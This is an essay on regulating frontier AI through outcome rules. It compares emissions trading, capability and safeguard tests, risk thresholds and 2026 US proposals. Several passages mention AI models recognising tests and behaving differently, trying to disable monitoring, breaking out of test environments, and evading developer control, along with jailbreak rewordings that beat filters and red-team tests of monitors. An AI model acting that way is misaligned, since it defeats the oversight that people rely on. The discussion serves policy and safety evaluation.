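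Plants had to install instruments in their chimneys that measured the gas around the clock, and send hourly figures to the EPA, which published them. Technicians checked the instruments every day against gas of known concentration, and specialists regularly compared them with separate equipment. When an instrument stopped working, the plant had to fill the missing hours with substitute figures, which assumed higher emissions the longer or more often the instrument failed. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed paid $2,000 for each excess ton, rising with inflation, and lost one of the following year's permits for each of those tons. Permits cost less than $200 for most of the 1990s, so buying one was far cheaper than breaking the rule, and almost every plant complied.

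| Year | Power plants' sulphur dioxide, million tons |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.7 |
| 1995 | 11.9 |
| 2000 | 11.2 |
| 2005 | 10.2 |
| 2010 | about 5 |

Emissions fell below the final cap in 2007, three years before the deadline, but the cap was only partly responsible. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport, and some plants would have switched to it without the cap. Much of the fall after 2005 came from plants preparing for stricter rules, and the 2008 recession reduced demand for electricity. Separate rainwater monitoring stations confirmed the fall in emissions, recording a large drop in sulphate across the eastern states, whereas Dutch fuel records had contradicted the European car tests.

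### Why the sulphur figures held up

The sulphur cap measured its result continuously and close to the harm, and outsiders could check the figures. Each of the other rules lacked at least one of these advantages.

| Rule | Who measured | When | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| European car limits | Laboratories that manufacturers paid | In a scheduled test | Fuel burned on a treadmill |
| US air quality limits | State and local agencies | Often one day in three or six | Particles at the monitor |
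| German bank capital | The banks | When they assessed the borrower | Their own forecast of default |
| New Zealand building code | Councils and private inspectors | During construction | Drawings and visible work |
| US sulphur cap | Power plants, with outside checks | Every hour | Gas leaving the chimney |

Power plants gained nothing by cutting emissions only for a test, because their emissions were measured continuously and they needed permits for every day's emissions. A plant that lost readings also risked having to hand in extra permits. An air agency, by contrast, can leave out up to a quarter of its scheduled samples, so it may benefit from losing the reading for a day with high pollution.

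Measurement succeeded at the power plants, even though they owned their monitors much as the banks owned their models, because outsiders had something to compare the figures with. A technician can put a known gas through a monitor and see whether the reading is right. The EPA can also compare a plant's reported emissions with the fuel it burns. A plant that burns a million tons of coal containing 1 per cent sulphur will produce roughly 20,000 tons of sulphur dioxide unless equipment removes it. A bank's supervisor has no such reference for a company's chance of default, and has to wait years for enough defaults to test the model.

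Trading gave plants a reason to keep improving, because every ton below a plant's allocation was worth money, whereas a county has no such reason to go further once its air meets the standard. But plants could also have made money by hiding emissions, so trading would probably have encouraged cheating if the monitors had been as easy to fool as the car test. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises governments to look closely at how they would enforce an outcome rule before choosing one, but does not oppose such rules in general.

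It also helped that sulphur does its damage gradually, so one bad week did little lasting harm. The EPA could add up a plant's emissions over a year and make it pay for any excess. An engineered pandemic would leave no time for that kind of correction.

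## Can the danger of an AI model be measured well enough for a legal limit?

A regulator can't measure the danger of an AI model as directly as the sulphur leaving a chimney. A legislature that wants an outcome rule for AI therefore has to choose a proxy for the danger, and the options range from the death toll after a catastrophe to the number of hours an expert needs to get around a model's filter. Deaths are the outcome people care about, but they can be counted only after the catastrophe. The expert's hours can be measured before the model is released, though people can disagree about how much danger they indicate.

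### Four things a law could limit

A limit on actual harm applies after the event, as when a court makes a developer pay for deaths its model helped cause. A limit on estimated risk applies beforehand and caps the probability of such deaths. A law can also cap a model's dangerous capabilities or set a minimum strength for its safeguards. The example clauses below are invented.

| What the law limits | Example for biological weapons | What someone has to establish |
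|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | A developer pays damages if its model contributes to an attack | The deaths, and the model's part in them |
| Estimated risk | The yearly chance that a model contributes to 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 | A probability that nobody can observe |
| Dangerous capability | With its safeguards off, the model must not supply more than two of twenty listed laboratory steps | What the model can do |
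| Strength of safeguards | With its safeguards on, expert testers must need at least 40 hours to obtain any listed step | How long the protections hold |

The original two-in-twenty clause mixed the last two kinds, because the testers would have used the model as customers receive it. A developer could then pass with either a harmless model or a dangerous one behind good filters. The difference matters if a thief copies the model's files, since the copy may not include the filters.

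Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, rank the available measures by how directly they measure danger. Capability ranks above computing power, but it doesn't account for how many people would misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, or how well society has prepared. Risk includes all of these factors but is the hardest to estimate. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. The companies that had published thresholds by then had based them on capabilities.

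### How long would a clean record have to be?

A safe AI developer and a fairly dangerous one will usually both have had no disasters, as with oil platforms. So a government that preferred to judge developers by whether disasters happen usually couldn't tell them apart.

Suppose a developer has a constant chance p of causing a disaster in any year. Its chance of going n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would have made the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So n years without a disaster rule out only yearly risks above about 3/n.

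| Yearly risk to rule out | Developer-years needed without a disaster | Calendar years with ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |

The standard in the last row is reasonable. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, according to Koessler and colleagues. If ten AI developers had each gone three years without a disaster, their combined record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 10 per cent each.

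Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the risk stays constant. Developers replace their models every few months, so a clean record with one generation is weak evidence about the next. Regulators can therefore use a limit on actual harm to punish a developer after a disaster, but not to show that a developer is safe.

Smaller events happen more often than disasters, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. If a regulator received a prompt report each time a model broke out of a test environment, it could at least see whether break-outs were becoming more common. But frequent events may have different causes from rare ones. On oil platforms, for example, the rate of injuries that keep people off work doesn't track the risk of an explosion.

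### Estimating a risk that nobody can observe

Aviation regulators have long worked with probabilities far too small to check by experience. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Proving that by observation would take three billion hours without such a failure.

Engineers can instead calculate a small probability from larger ones. If three separate systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, so it would be wrong if a single fire could burn through the cables of all three.

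The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards only if they fail independently. If a model's trained refusals and a separate filter each stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 gets through. But a rewording that gets past the model may also get past the filter, and people who want the information will search for one that does. In the worst case, the filter misses every request that the model fails to refuse, and 1 in 100 gets through.

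Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in a risk limit. It concerns harm to the public directly, so developers don't waste effort addressing capabilities that turn out to be harmless. It lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas separate capability limits might accidentally allow ten times as much danger from one as from the other. A company that has to commit to a figure in advance can't look at its risk estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. The limit also won't go out of date when someone invents a better safeguard.

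However, there have been few incidents to learn from, so risk estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. Koessler and colleagues also expect that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low risk estimates, as German banks did for their loans.

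One remedy they discuss is to have a different assessor judge each stage of the danger, so that no assessor would know what answer the company needed. For a biological attack, separate people would judge how much a model helps with the initial idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

Splitting the estimate among several assessors makes it harder to bias deliberately but does little about errors made out of ignorance, because those errors multiply. Suppose the final figure is the product of five probabilities, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the result will be 32 times too high or too low. The method is also vulnerable to pressure. If a company got each assessor to lower their answer by 30 per cent, the final estimate would fall by 83 per cent, though no single answer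 would look badly wrong.

A legislature would also have to choose the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators call acceptable ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. British authorities used the higher probability for transporting dangerous substances, and Swiss authorities used the lower one for fixed installations and tunnels. Few regulators seem to have set their figures by weighing costs against benefits, and most appear to have copied somebody else's.

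The scope of a limit matters as much as the number. A limit on harm within 12 months fits a company's business year, but it would leave out a weapon that takes several years to build. If the limit covers only the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible, each developer can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. American rocket regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards at a launch, and later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but an operator could then accept more risk from one hazard and less from another.

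Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk estimates to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on those limits when deciding whether to release a model. Companies should not apply either automatically while risk estimates remain so poor. The researchers still think regulators should explore risk limits, because companies already accept some level of risk on everybody's behalf whenever they release a model.

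The American proposals of 2026 mostly stay within that advice. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for thresholds expressed as model behaviour or test results. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that would require developers to assess every six months the risk remaining after their safeguards. An outside evaluator would then state publicly whether it disagreed. The framework sets a useful standard for these reports, which is that a reader of the public version should reach a similar conclusion to someone who has seen everything. But it defines the unacceptable level of risk only as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", so two evaluators could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a developer had exceeded it.

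### How far can anyone trust a test of ability?

Koessler and colleagues favour capability limits because tests of a model are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. But the tests are still uncertain enough that a model near a legal limit could wrongly pass or fail.

Some of the trouble is chance. Suppose a regulator draws the twenty laboratory steps at random from a large pool, and a model can supply a fifth of the pool, which is twice the limit. The model will still pass about 21 per cent of the time, by supplying two steps or fewer. If the developer may take the test three times with fresh steps and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to 50 per cent. A developer whose model is exactly at the limit, and who takes the test once, will fail about a third of the time. With 100 steps and a limit of ten, the first model would pass a single test less than 1 per cent of the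 time, but the biologists would have five times as much work.

Tests also become less useful over time. The questions in a benchmark, a fixed set used to compare models, can leak onto the internet and then into training data, after which a good score may reflect memory instead of skill. A leaked danger test could produce a falsely low score if the developer trained the model to refuse the listed steps. A test also becomes less useful when every new model scores near the top, because it no longer separates a model slightly over the limit from one far over it.

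Fresh, secret test questions prevent leaks but make results harder to compare. A team that spends a week with an unfiltered model will uncover more of what it can do than a team that spends an afternoon with the public version, so a low score partly reflects the testers' skill, time and access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves, or even for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

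Even evidence from inside the leading companies can be unclear. It was inconclusive on GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber ability, and METR found it ambiguous at Anthropic. A court deciding whether a company had crossed a legal limit would want clearer evidence.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, much as Volkswagen's cars did.

These weaknesses cast more doubt on a test that finds no danger than on one that does. If a competent tester obtains working instructions from a model, the model can produce them, whatever the flaws in the test. If the tester fails, someone else may later succeed with a better prompt. A law could therefore make a bad result binding at once but treat a good one as provisional, and require the developer to repeat the test every few months and whenever it gives the model new tools.

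### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

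The figures come from California's SB 53, where they only define the dangers that a developer's plan must cover. Under the draft bill, the government has to prove that the figures are met before it can stop anything.

Although it mentions casualties, this is a limit on estimated risk, because the judge would have to rule before anyone was hurt. The limit is incomplete, because the draft specifies a severity but no probability, and has only the word "imminent" in its place. A hypothetical model with a 90 per cent chance of helping someone kill 60 people next month has an expected death toll of 54. Another, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people within the next five years, has an expected death toll of 1,000. The first fits the draft's wording far better, even though its expected death toll is much lower.

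Safety advocates objected mainly to how much the government would have to prove. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model.

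Anthropic's own June framework was stricter on some of these points. It suggested exploring licences for evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers. Random assignment would be similar to the arrangement that cut false reports in Gujarat. The framework also included the option of an agency that could impose fines or bans directly, though it listed court approval as one way to prevent abuse.

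Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came straight from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and someone could abuse it, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino had compared the procedure to urgent action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety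 backlash*).

Under the ARI blueprint, the government could act first by issuing an emergency order that takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the review took too long. The government would still need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, so the proposal changes who bears the burden of delay more than it changes what the government has to prove.

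Lowering the figures would help with events like the July break-ins, where officials would have had to argue from a modest theft to a much larger one. It would help less with a pandemic, which would exceed the limit whether it was set at 50 casualties or 5,000. A biologist can show a judge that a model supplied nine of twenty laboratory steps, but that doesn't prove an attack is imminent. Cimino described the aim as blocking a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", backed by an evaluator's assessment. The limit would be much easier to enforce than the one in the draft if the law used those terms and set one test for capabilities and another for safeguards.

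### OpenAI's gates

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules linked to what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI's proposals include "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates" before a developer deploys a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI also wants developers to monitor models for misalignment and to give prompt written notice when one gets round its security controls.

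A gate is an outcome rule only if it has a pass mark and blocks any model that fails. Suppose a law said that a model must not try to disable its monitoring in more than 1 in 1,000 simulated tasks. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tasks without an attempt would be enough, and computers can run that many simulations far more cheaply than biologists can repeat laboratory questions. But no number of simulations can establish that the model will act the same way on a real task with real access. Alignment tests are especially prone to this problem, because they measure how a model chooses to behave, and a model that recognises the simulation could choose differently.

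OpenAI's earlier proposals were vague about both the limit and how it would be enforced. In June it published a policy blueprint centred on a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not have blocked a release, and that a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency was understaffed, models could therefore have been released without evaluation. The blueprint did not define its central term, "severe risk", and CAISI would have worked out the tests later with the companies it was evaluating. As a precedent, the institute cites a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

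The September statement is firmer, at least in wording. The Next Web observes that well-resourced developers already do everything on the statement's list, which makes the list easy to accept and leaves open whether a gate would ever have stopped one of OpenAI's own releases. A legislator could find out by asking OpenAI which of its past models would have failed.

### Stopping models without a published limit

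While Congress debated limits, the Trump administration began restricting models without publishing any limits of its own. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary programme for the government to review advanced models, mainly for their cyber abilities, for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a mandatory licence, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

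On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*). The department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 30 June, after reviewing the security concerns (for the dates, see Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had confirmed, under pressure from the administration, that it would release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. It added that this should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

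The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government reached an agreement with the group in September and then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

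The government's conduct had some advantages. It could act within days on a danger that no statute addressed, and it could reverse itself within three weeks. A secret test is also harder to game than the American air monitors were, because their sampling dates were public. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether the export order was justified, since that depends on how serious the security flaw that prompted it was.

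A regulator can keep the test questions secret and still publish the limit. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep tests classified but publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. A developer would then know whether it faced a review and could prepare for it without knowing the questions. If both the limit and the test are secret, a developer can't tell how much safety work is enough, and a court or a competitor can't tell whether officials treated two similar models alike. Bullock objects that Anthropic had no due process. Such a system would make it easier for officials to favour one company, and would leave fair officials unable to prove that they had been fair.

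### Results that testers can measure now

Safeguards are easier to test than the risk of a disaster because testers can attack them as often as they like. The 3/n rule works well here, although it gave no useful limit when applied to accident records. Suppose ten teams of experts each spend 40 hours trying to get a listed laboratory step out of a model despite its safeguards, and none succeeds. The highest plausible rate is then 3 successes in 400 team-hours, or about one success every 133 team-hours, and a regulator could have that figure within two weeks.

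The figure's meaning depends on how many people attack the model. If 1,000 people as skilled as the experts each spent ten hours on it, they could succeed up to 75 times. If even one of them posts a working method online, others can use it. A rule that sets a minimum number of hours needed to defeat a safeguard should therefore also set a maximum time for the developer to close a gap once someone finds it. An outsider can measure both times.

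Testers' skill would need checking too, much as technicians check a chimney monitor against a known gas. A regulator could have each team first attack an older system with known weaknesses, and disregard results from any team that missed them. This would make it harder for a developer to pass by hiring mediocre testers.

Monitoring can be measured the same way. An inspector could plant 300 disguised attacks among ordinary requests, or have a model attempt forbidden actions inside the company's systems, and count how many the monitors catch. If they catch all 300, the miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. The inspector could also time how long staff take to shut down a misbehaving model, and security specialists could try to steal a dummy file stored beside the real ones. Anthropic's June framework already calls for developers to run regular mock break-ins and report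 the kinds of weakness they find. This would become an outcome rule if the law set a result the defences had to achieve.

A developer can game these limits as well. It might learn which attacks the usual testers tend to use and block those, so the regulator has to keep bringing in new testers. It might also make the filter so strict that a vaccine researcher can't get an answer, unless the law counts wrongly refused requests as well as dangerous ones that get through. Planted attacks also cover only tricks the inspector has thought of, not ones a more capable model might invent.

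These tests also don't help with a model whose files anyone can download, since whoever has the files can remove the refusals and run the model without a filter. Only a limit on capability, applied before the developer publishes the files, would address that danger. The unpublished federal framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so only the test before release matters for them.

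## How does each kind of rule affect innovation?

A law that required safeguards to achieve a set result would give developers a reason to invent better ones. But the people who invented them might otherwise have worked on making a model more useful. A rule can therefore slow innovation overall while also changing what people try to invent. It makes sense to judge these effects separately, because some people would welcome slower progress in AI but hardly anyone wants slower progress on safety.

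Economists know more about how rules redirect invention than about how much rules slow it. Much of their evidence comes from pollution control, where they can count patents.

### Cheaper scrubbers, then better ones

Before the cap on sulphur dioxide, American power plants faced a more prescriptive rule. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act made most new coal-fired plants install scrubbers to remove 90 per cent of the gas from their exhaust, or 70 per cent if their emissions were very low. Congress wanted to protect the jobs of high-sulphur coal miners, since power companies might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal. In 1990 Congress dropped the requirement and introduced tradable permits.

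Suppose a plant would produce 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. A scrubber that removes 90 per cent leaves 5,000 tons, and one that removes 95 per cent leaves 2,500. Under the old rule, the plant would gain nothing from removing the extra 2,500 tons. With permits at $100 a ton, close to their lowest price in the 1990s, it would gain $250,000 a year.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used patents and the records of 180 scrubbers to study the effect of this change. Inventors did not become more productive after 1990, and patenting of sulphur controls had peaked years earlier, under the old rule. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much sulphur they removed. Patents from the 1990s also made scrubbers cheaper to run, and a typical year's worth of them raised the share of sulphur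 removed by about 1.6 per cent.

Scrubber performance fits this account. Of the scrubbers installed under the 90 per cent rule, 44 per cent removed exactly 90 per cent and only 17 per cent removed more. After 1990, 73 per cent of new scrubbers removed at least 95 per cent.

Plants could choose whether to install a scrubber after 1990, so the buyers were probably those with the most to gain from a good one. The government also gave extra permits to some plants whose equipment removed at least 90 per cent, though this doesn't explain why so many removed 95 per cent. Another possibility is that inventors had designed better scrubbers in the 1970s but nobody had installed them. Popp tested this by assuming that an invention took 17 years to have its full effect, but the older patents still made almost no difference.

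Permits may also have reduced the total amount of invention. More than half of the emissions cuts in 1995 came from changing fuel, mostly to low-sulphur coal, and a plant that burns cleaner coal doesn't need a better scrubber. Similarly, an AI developer could reasonably meet a limit on a model's biological knowledge by deleting virology papers from its training data, without developing new technology such as better filters.

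The old rule already required a result, so the change in 1990 was not simply from regulating means to regulating ends. The 90 per cent figure was a pass mark, while the permits paid for every additional ton removed. Most outcome rules proposed for AI are also pass marks. A developer whose model supplied none of the twenty laboratory steps would gain no more than one whose model supplied two, so developers would look mainly for cheaper ways to pass.

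A pass mark might still prompt more innovation in AI than it did in coal. Removing 90 per cent of the sulphur was about as hard in 1989 as in 1979, but keeping a model within the two-step limit gets harder as models become more capable in biology. Developers would therefore have to improve their safeguards to keep releasing better models.

A regulator could instead raise the standard whenever a firm beat it, but then firms would have a reason to hide what they could do. Popp mentions this danger but doesn't test it. From 1987, American officials told companies seeking permits for major new plants to start with the most stringent pollution control available, and to reject it only if it was technically or economically infeasible. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that invented an expensive new filter might have to use it on every model, though it would have less to fear if its competitors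 had to buy the filter too.

### Research budgets in seven countries

Popp studied one technology in one country. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009) used a 2003 postal survey of about 4,200 factories in the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Hungary and Norway. Managers rated how much different environmental policies affected their plant and said whether the plant had a dedicated environmental research budget. Only 9 per cent of the plants had one.

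Plants where performance standards mattered were more likely to have such a budget. By the study's estimates, an average plant's chance of having one would rise from 9 per cent to about 13 per cent if these standards were important to it. Rules that prescribed a technology made no detectable difference, and neither did pollution taxes, although economists usually expect taxes to encourage the most invention. Lanoie and colleagues suggest that these taxes were too rare and too low to have much effect.

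The result for performance standards is only borderline statistically significant. Strictness had a clearer effect. Plants under very strict policies were more likely to have a research budget than plants under moderate ones, and plants under lax policies were less likely to have one. A lax outcome rule may therefore prompt less research than a strict rule of another kind. This matters for AI because developers can already meet many of the proposed requirements.

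The survey found no support for the business scholar Michael Porter's theory that well-designed environmental rules lead to enough innovation to pay for themselves. In the main analysis, plants under very strict policies were less likely to report a profit.

These findings show only correlations between survey answers. A plant that already did environmental research might also have paid more attention to performance standards. About three-quarters of the managers who received the survey did not reply, and those who did described their own plants. The study also counted a research budget of any size, so it can't show how much research the rules produced or whether that research led to anything.

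### Doing research to escape a spending rule

India's 2 per cent law on social spending inadvertently gave some companies a reason to spend more on research. A company was exempt if its profit stayed below 50 million rupees and its sales and net worth were also below their limits. A company expecting a profit of 51 million would owe about 1 million rupees for good causes, plus the cost of organising the projects. If it spent another 1.5 million on research, its profit would fall to 49.5 million and it would owe nothing.

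*Do social policies foster innovation?* (Gangopadhyay and Homroy, 2023) found that some companies seem to have done this. In the data for 2010 to 2013, listed companies earned just under 50 million rupees about as often as just over. From 2014 to 2019, they landed within 10 million rupees below the line 1,890 times and within 10 million above it fewer than 700 times. Companies just below the line also raised their research spending by about 3 per cent relative to companies further down, but did not raise spending on wages, advertising or overheads. Dharmapala and Khanna had found no such clustering soon after the law took effect, perhaps because companies needed time to adjust.

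Chinese firms renamed office costs as research to reach their research threshold. That would not have helped these companies, because renaming costs leaves profit unchanged. They had to report a real increase in costs. The only companies that responded were those that had done research before the law, presumably because a company without a laboratory would find it cheaper to give the money to charity.

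Companies near the line that increased their research filed about 1.3 more patent applications and announced two more new products than those that did not. These gains are large relative to the extra spending. Companies in this group spent an average of 37 million rupees on research, so a 3 per cent rise is only about 1.1 million rupees, or less than $20,000 a year. Gangopadhyay and Homroy accept that the extra spending may not have caused the extra patents. Companies with promising ideas may have chosen to spend more on research.

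The extra research came from companies avoiding the compulsory spending, so the study isn't evidence that compulsory spending produces innovation. It does show that companies will change what they do to stay on the cheaper side of a legal threshold.

### French firms that stay below 50 employees

AI laws have coverage thresholds, and a company might limit its growth to stay below one. French labour law is a well-studied example. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. France has an unusually large number of firms just below that size.

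Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms, most with between 10 and 100 employees. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with patents drops suddenly just below 50 employees, which the researchers call an "innovation valley". A new product could make a firm grow, but a firm with 48 employees has less to gain from growing.

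Firms near the threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the study also examined how firms responded when demand for their exports rose. If a French company sold car parts to China, for example, a boom in Chinese demand would give it a reason to expand that had nothing to do with French law. Exporters generally patented more after such a boom, but the increase was much smaller among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

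Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules were equivalent to a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the loss came from firms that had already reached the threshold of 50 employees, since the rules continue to cost a firm money after it crosses. The rules reduced only minor improvements. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway preferred an invention big enough to take it well past 50 employees, and the researchers found no drop in radical patents.

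The valley probably doesn't carry over to the companies that California's and New York's laws cover. A French firm can stay below 50 employees by not hiring one more person, but an AI company with $490 million in revenue would have to turn away customers to stay below $500 million. That makes sense only if compliance costs more than the company would earn from those customers. There are also too few such companies for a gap in the middle to show up in statistics. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

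The computing threshold would be easier to avoid, because a company could train an equally capable model with less computing power. A law with that threshold therefore adds a small incentive to train efficiently, which makes capable models cheaper to build and harder to regulate. Developers already want efficiency because computing power is expensive, so the law is unlikely to be their main reason. Most of Anthropic's recent models fall below the threshold, yet the company wants it lowered, which suggests it isn't trying to avoid the law.

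Lower thresholds would reach companies more like the French ones. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would cover developers that spend over $100 million a year on computing power for their models, provided a single model costs more than $5 million. A start-up spending $95 million might well delay an experiment to stay outside that law. It would have less reason to delay if duties increased in steps, as they do in the European Union. A developer there must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy once a model reaches 10^23 operations, and heavier safety duties normally begin at 10^25.

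### What compliance might cost

Whether a company would try to avoid a law depends on how much it costs to obey. The US Commerce Department estimated that cost for a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden's executive order. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report to the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, compares the department's estimate with others, including official estimates for two sets of California privacy rules that affect AI.

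| Rule | Source of the estimate | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports on advanced models | Commerce Department | 333 hours a year, if 15 companies shared the total of 5,000 |
| Federal reports on advanced models | Peko Wan, head of the payments company Pundi X | $570,000 to $815,500 a year |
| Federal reports on advanced models | Three chatbots that Rinehart questioned | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
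| California privacy risk assessments | Economists working for the state | 120 hours, or about $6,800, in the first year |
| California rules on automated decisions | Economists working for the state | 240 to 360 hours, or $21,900 to $32,800, in the first year |

If lawyers did all 333 hours of work at about $101 an hour, the wage California's economists used, the federal reports would cost a company about $34,000 a year. Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that its estimate was much too low. They may be right, though their members had an interest in a high figure. Rinehart notes that agencies often rely on individual analysts' judgement and rarely check their estimates afterwards. In 2018, government auditors found that one agency had underestimated the cost of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, and that another estimate was more than 12 million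 hours too high. The chatbots' answers are guesses that differ by a factor of four.

Even Wan's highest figure is small for a large frontier developer, at 0.16 per cent of $500 million in revenue. If a company of that size made $100 million in profit, the reports would cost it 0.8 per cent of that profit, less than a third of the burden that Aghion and colleagues estimate for French firms. If all 15 companies paid Wan's highest figure, the total would be about $12 million a year.

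The California privacy rules cost far more in total because they could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. The state's economists expect these businesses to spend $207 million on risk assessments in the first year and $835 million to comply with the rules for automated decisions. After the first year, the economists expect the risk assessments to cost at most $62 million a year, which brings their ten-year total to less than $0.8 billion. Rinehart's estimate of that total, $4 billion to $7 billion, doesn't follow from these figures.

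A frontier AI law can cost a developer much more than the paperwork it requires. Suppose a company has $20 billion in yearly revenue and a new model would add 10 per cent to that. A one-month delay would cost the company about $167 million in sales, roughly 200 times Wan's highest figure. A test or review before release could cause such a delay under a practice rule or an outcome rule, but a duty to publish a plan would not.

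The cost of a spending rule is easier to predict. The invented developer with a $10 billion research budget and $200 million of alignment work would have to find another $300 million to meet a 5 per cent quota under the narrowest definition of safety. If it took the money from work on more capable models, that work would slow down. But the money would fund research rather than paperwork, so how much innovation society lost would depend on what the safety researchers discovered.

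### Would a spending rule create a field of safety research?

Supporters of a spending rule can argue that it would create a field of safety innovation by giving researchers steady jobs and suppliers customers. It would also let people work on hazards for which nobody has a test, whereas an outcome rule gives developers a reason to fund safety work only if it helps them pass the required tests.

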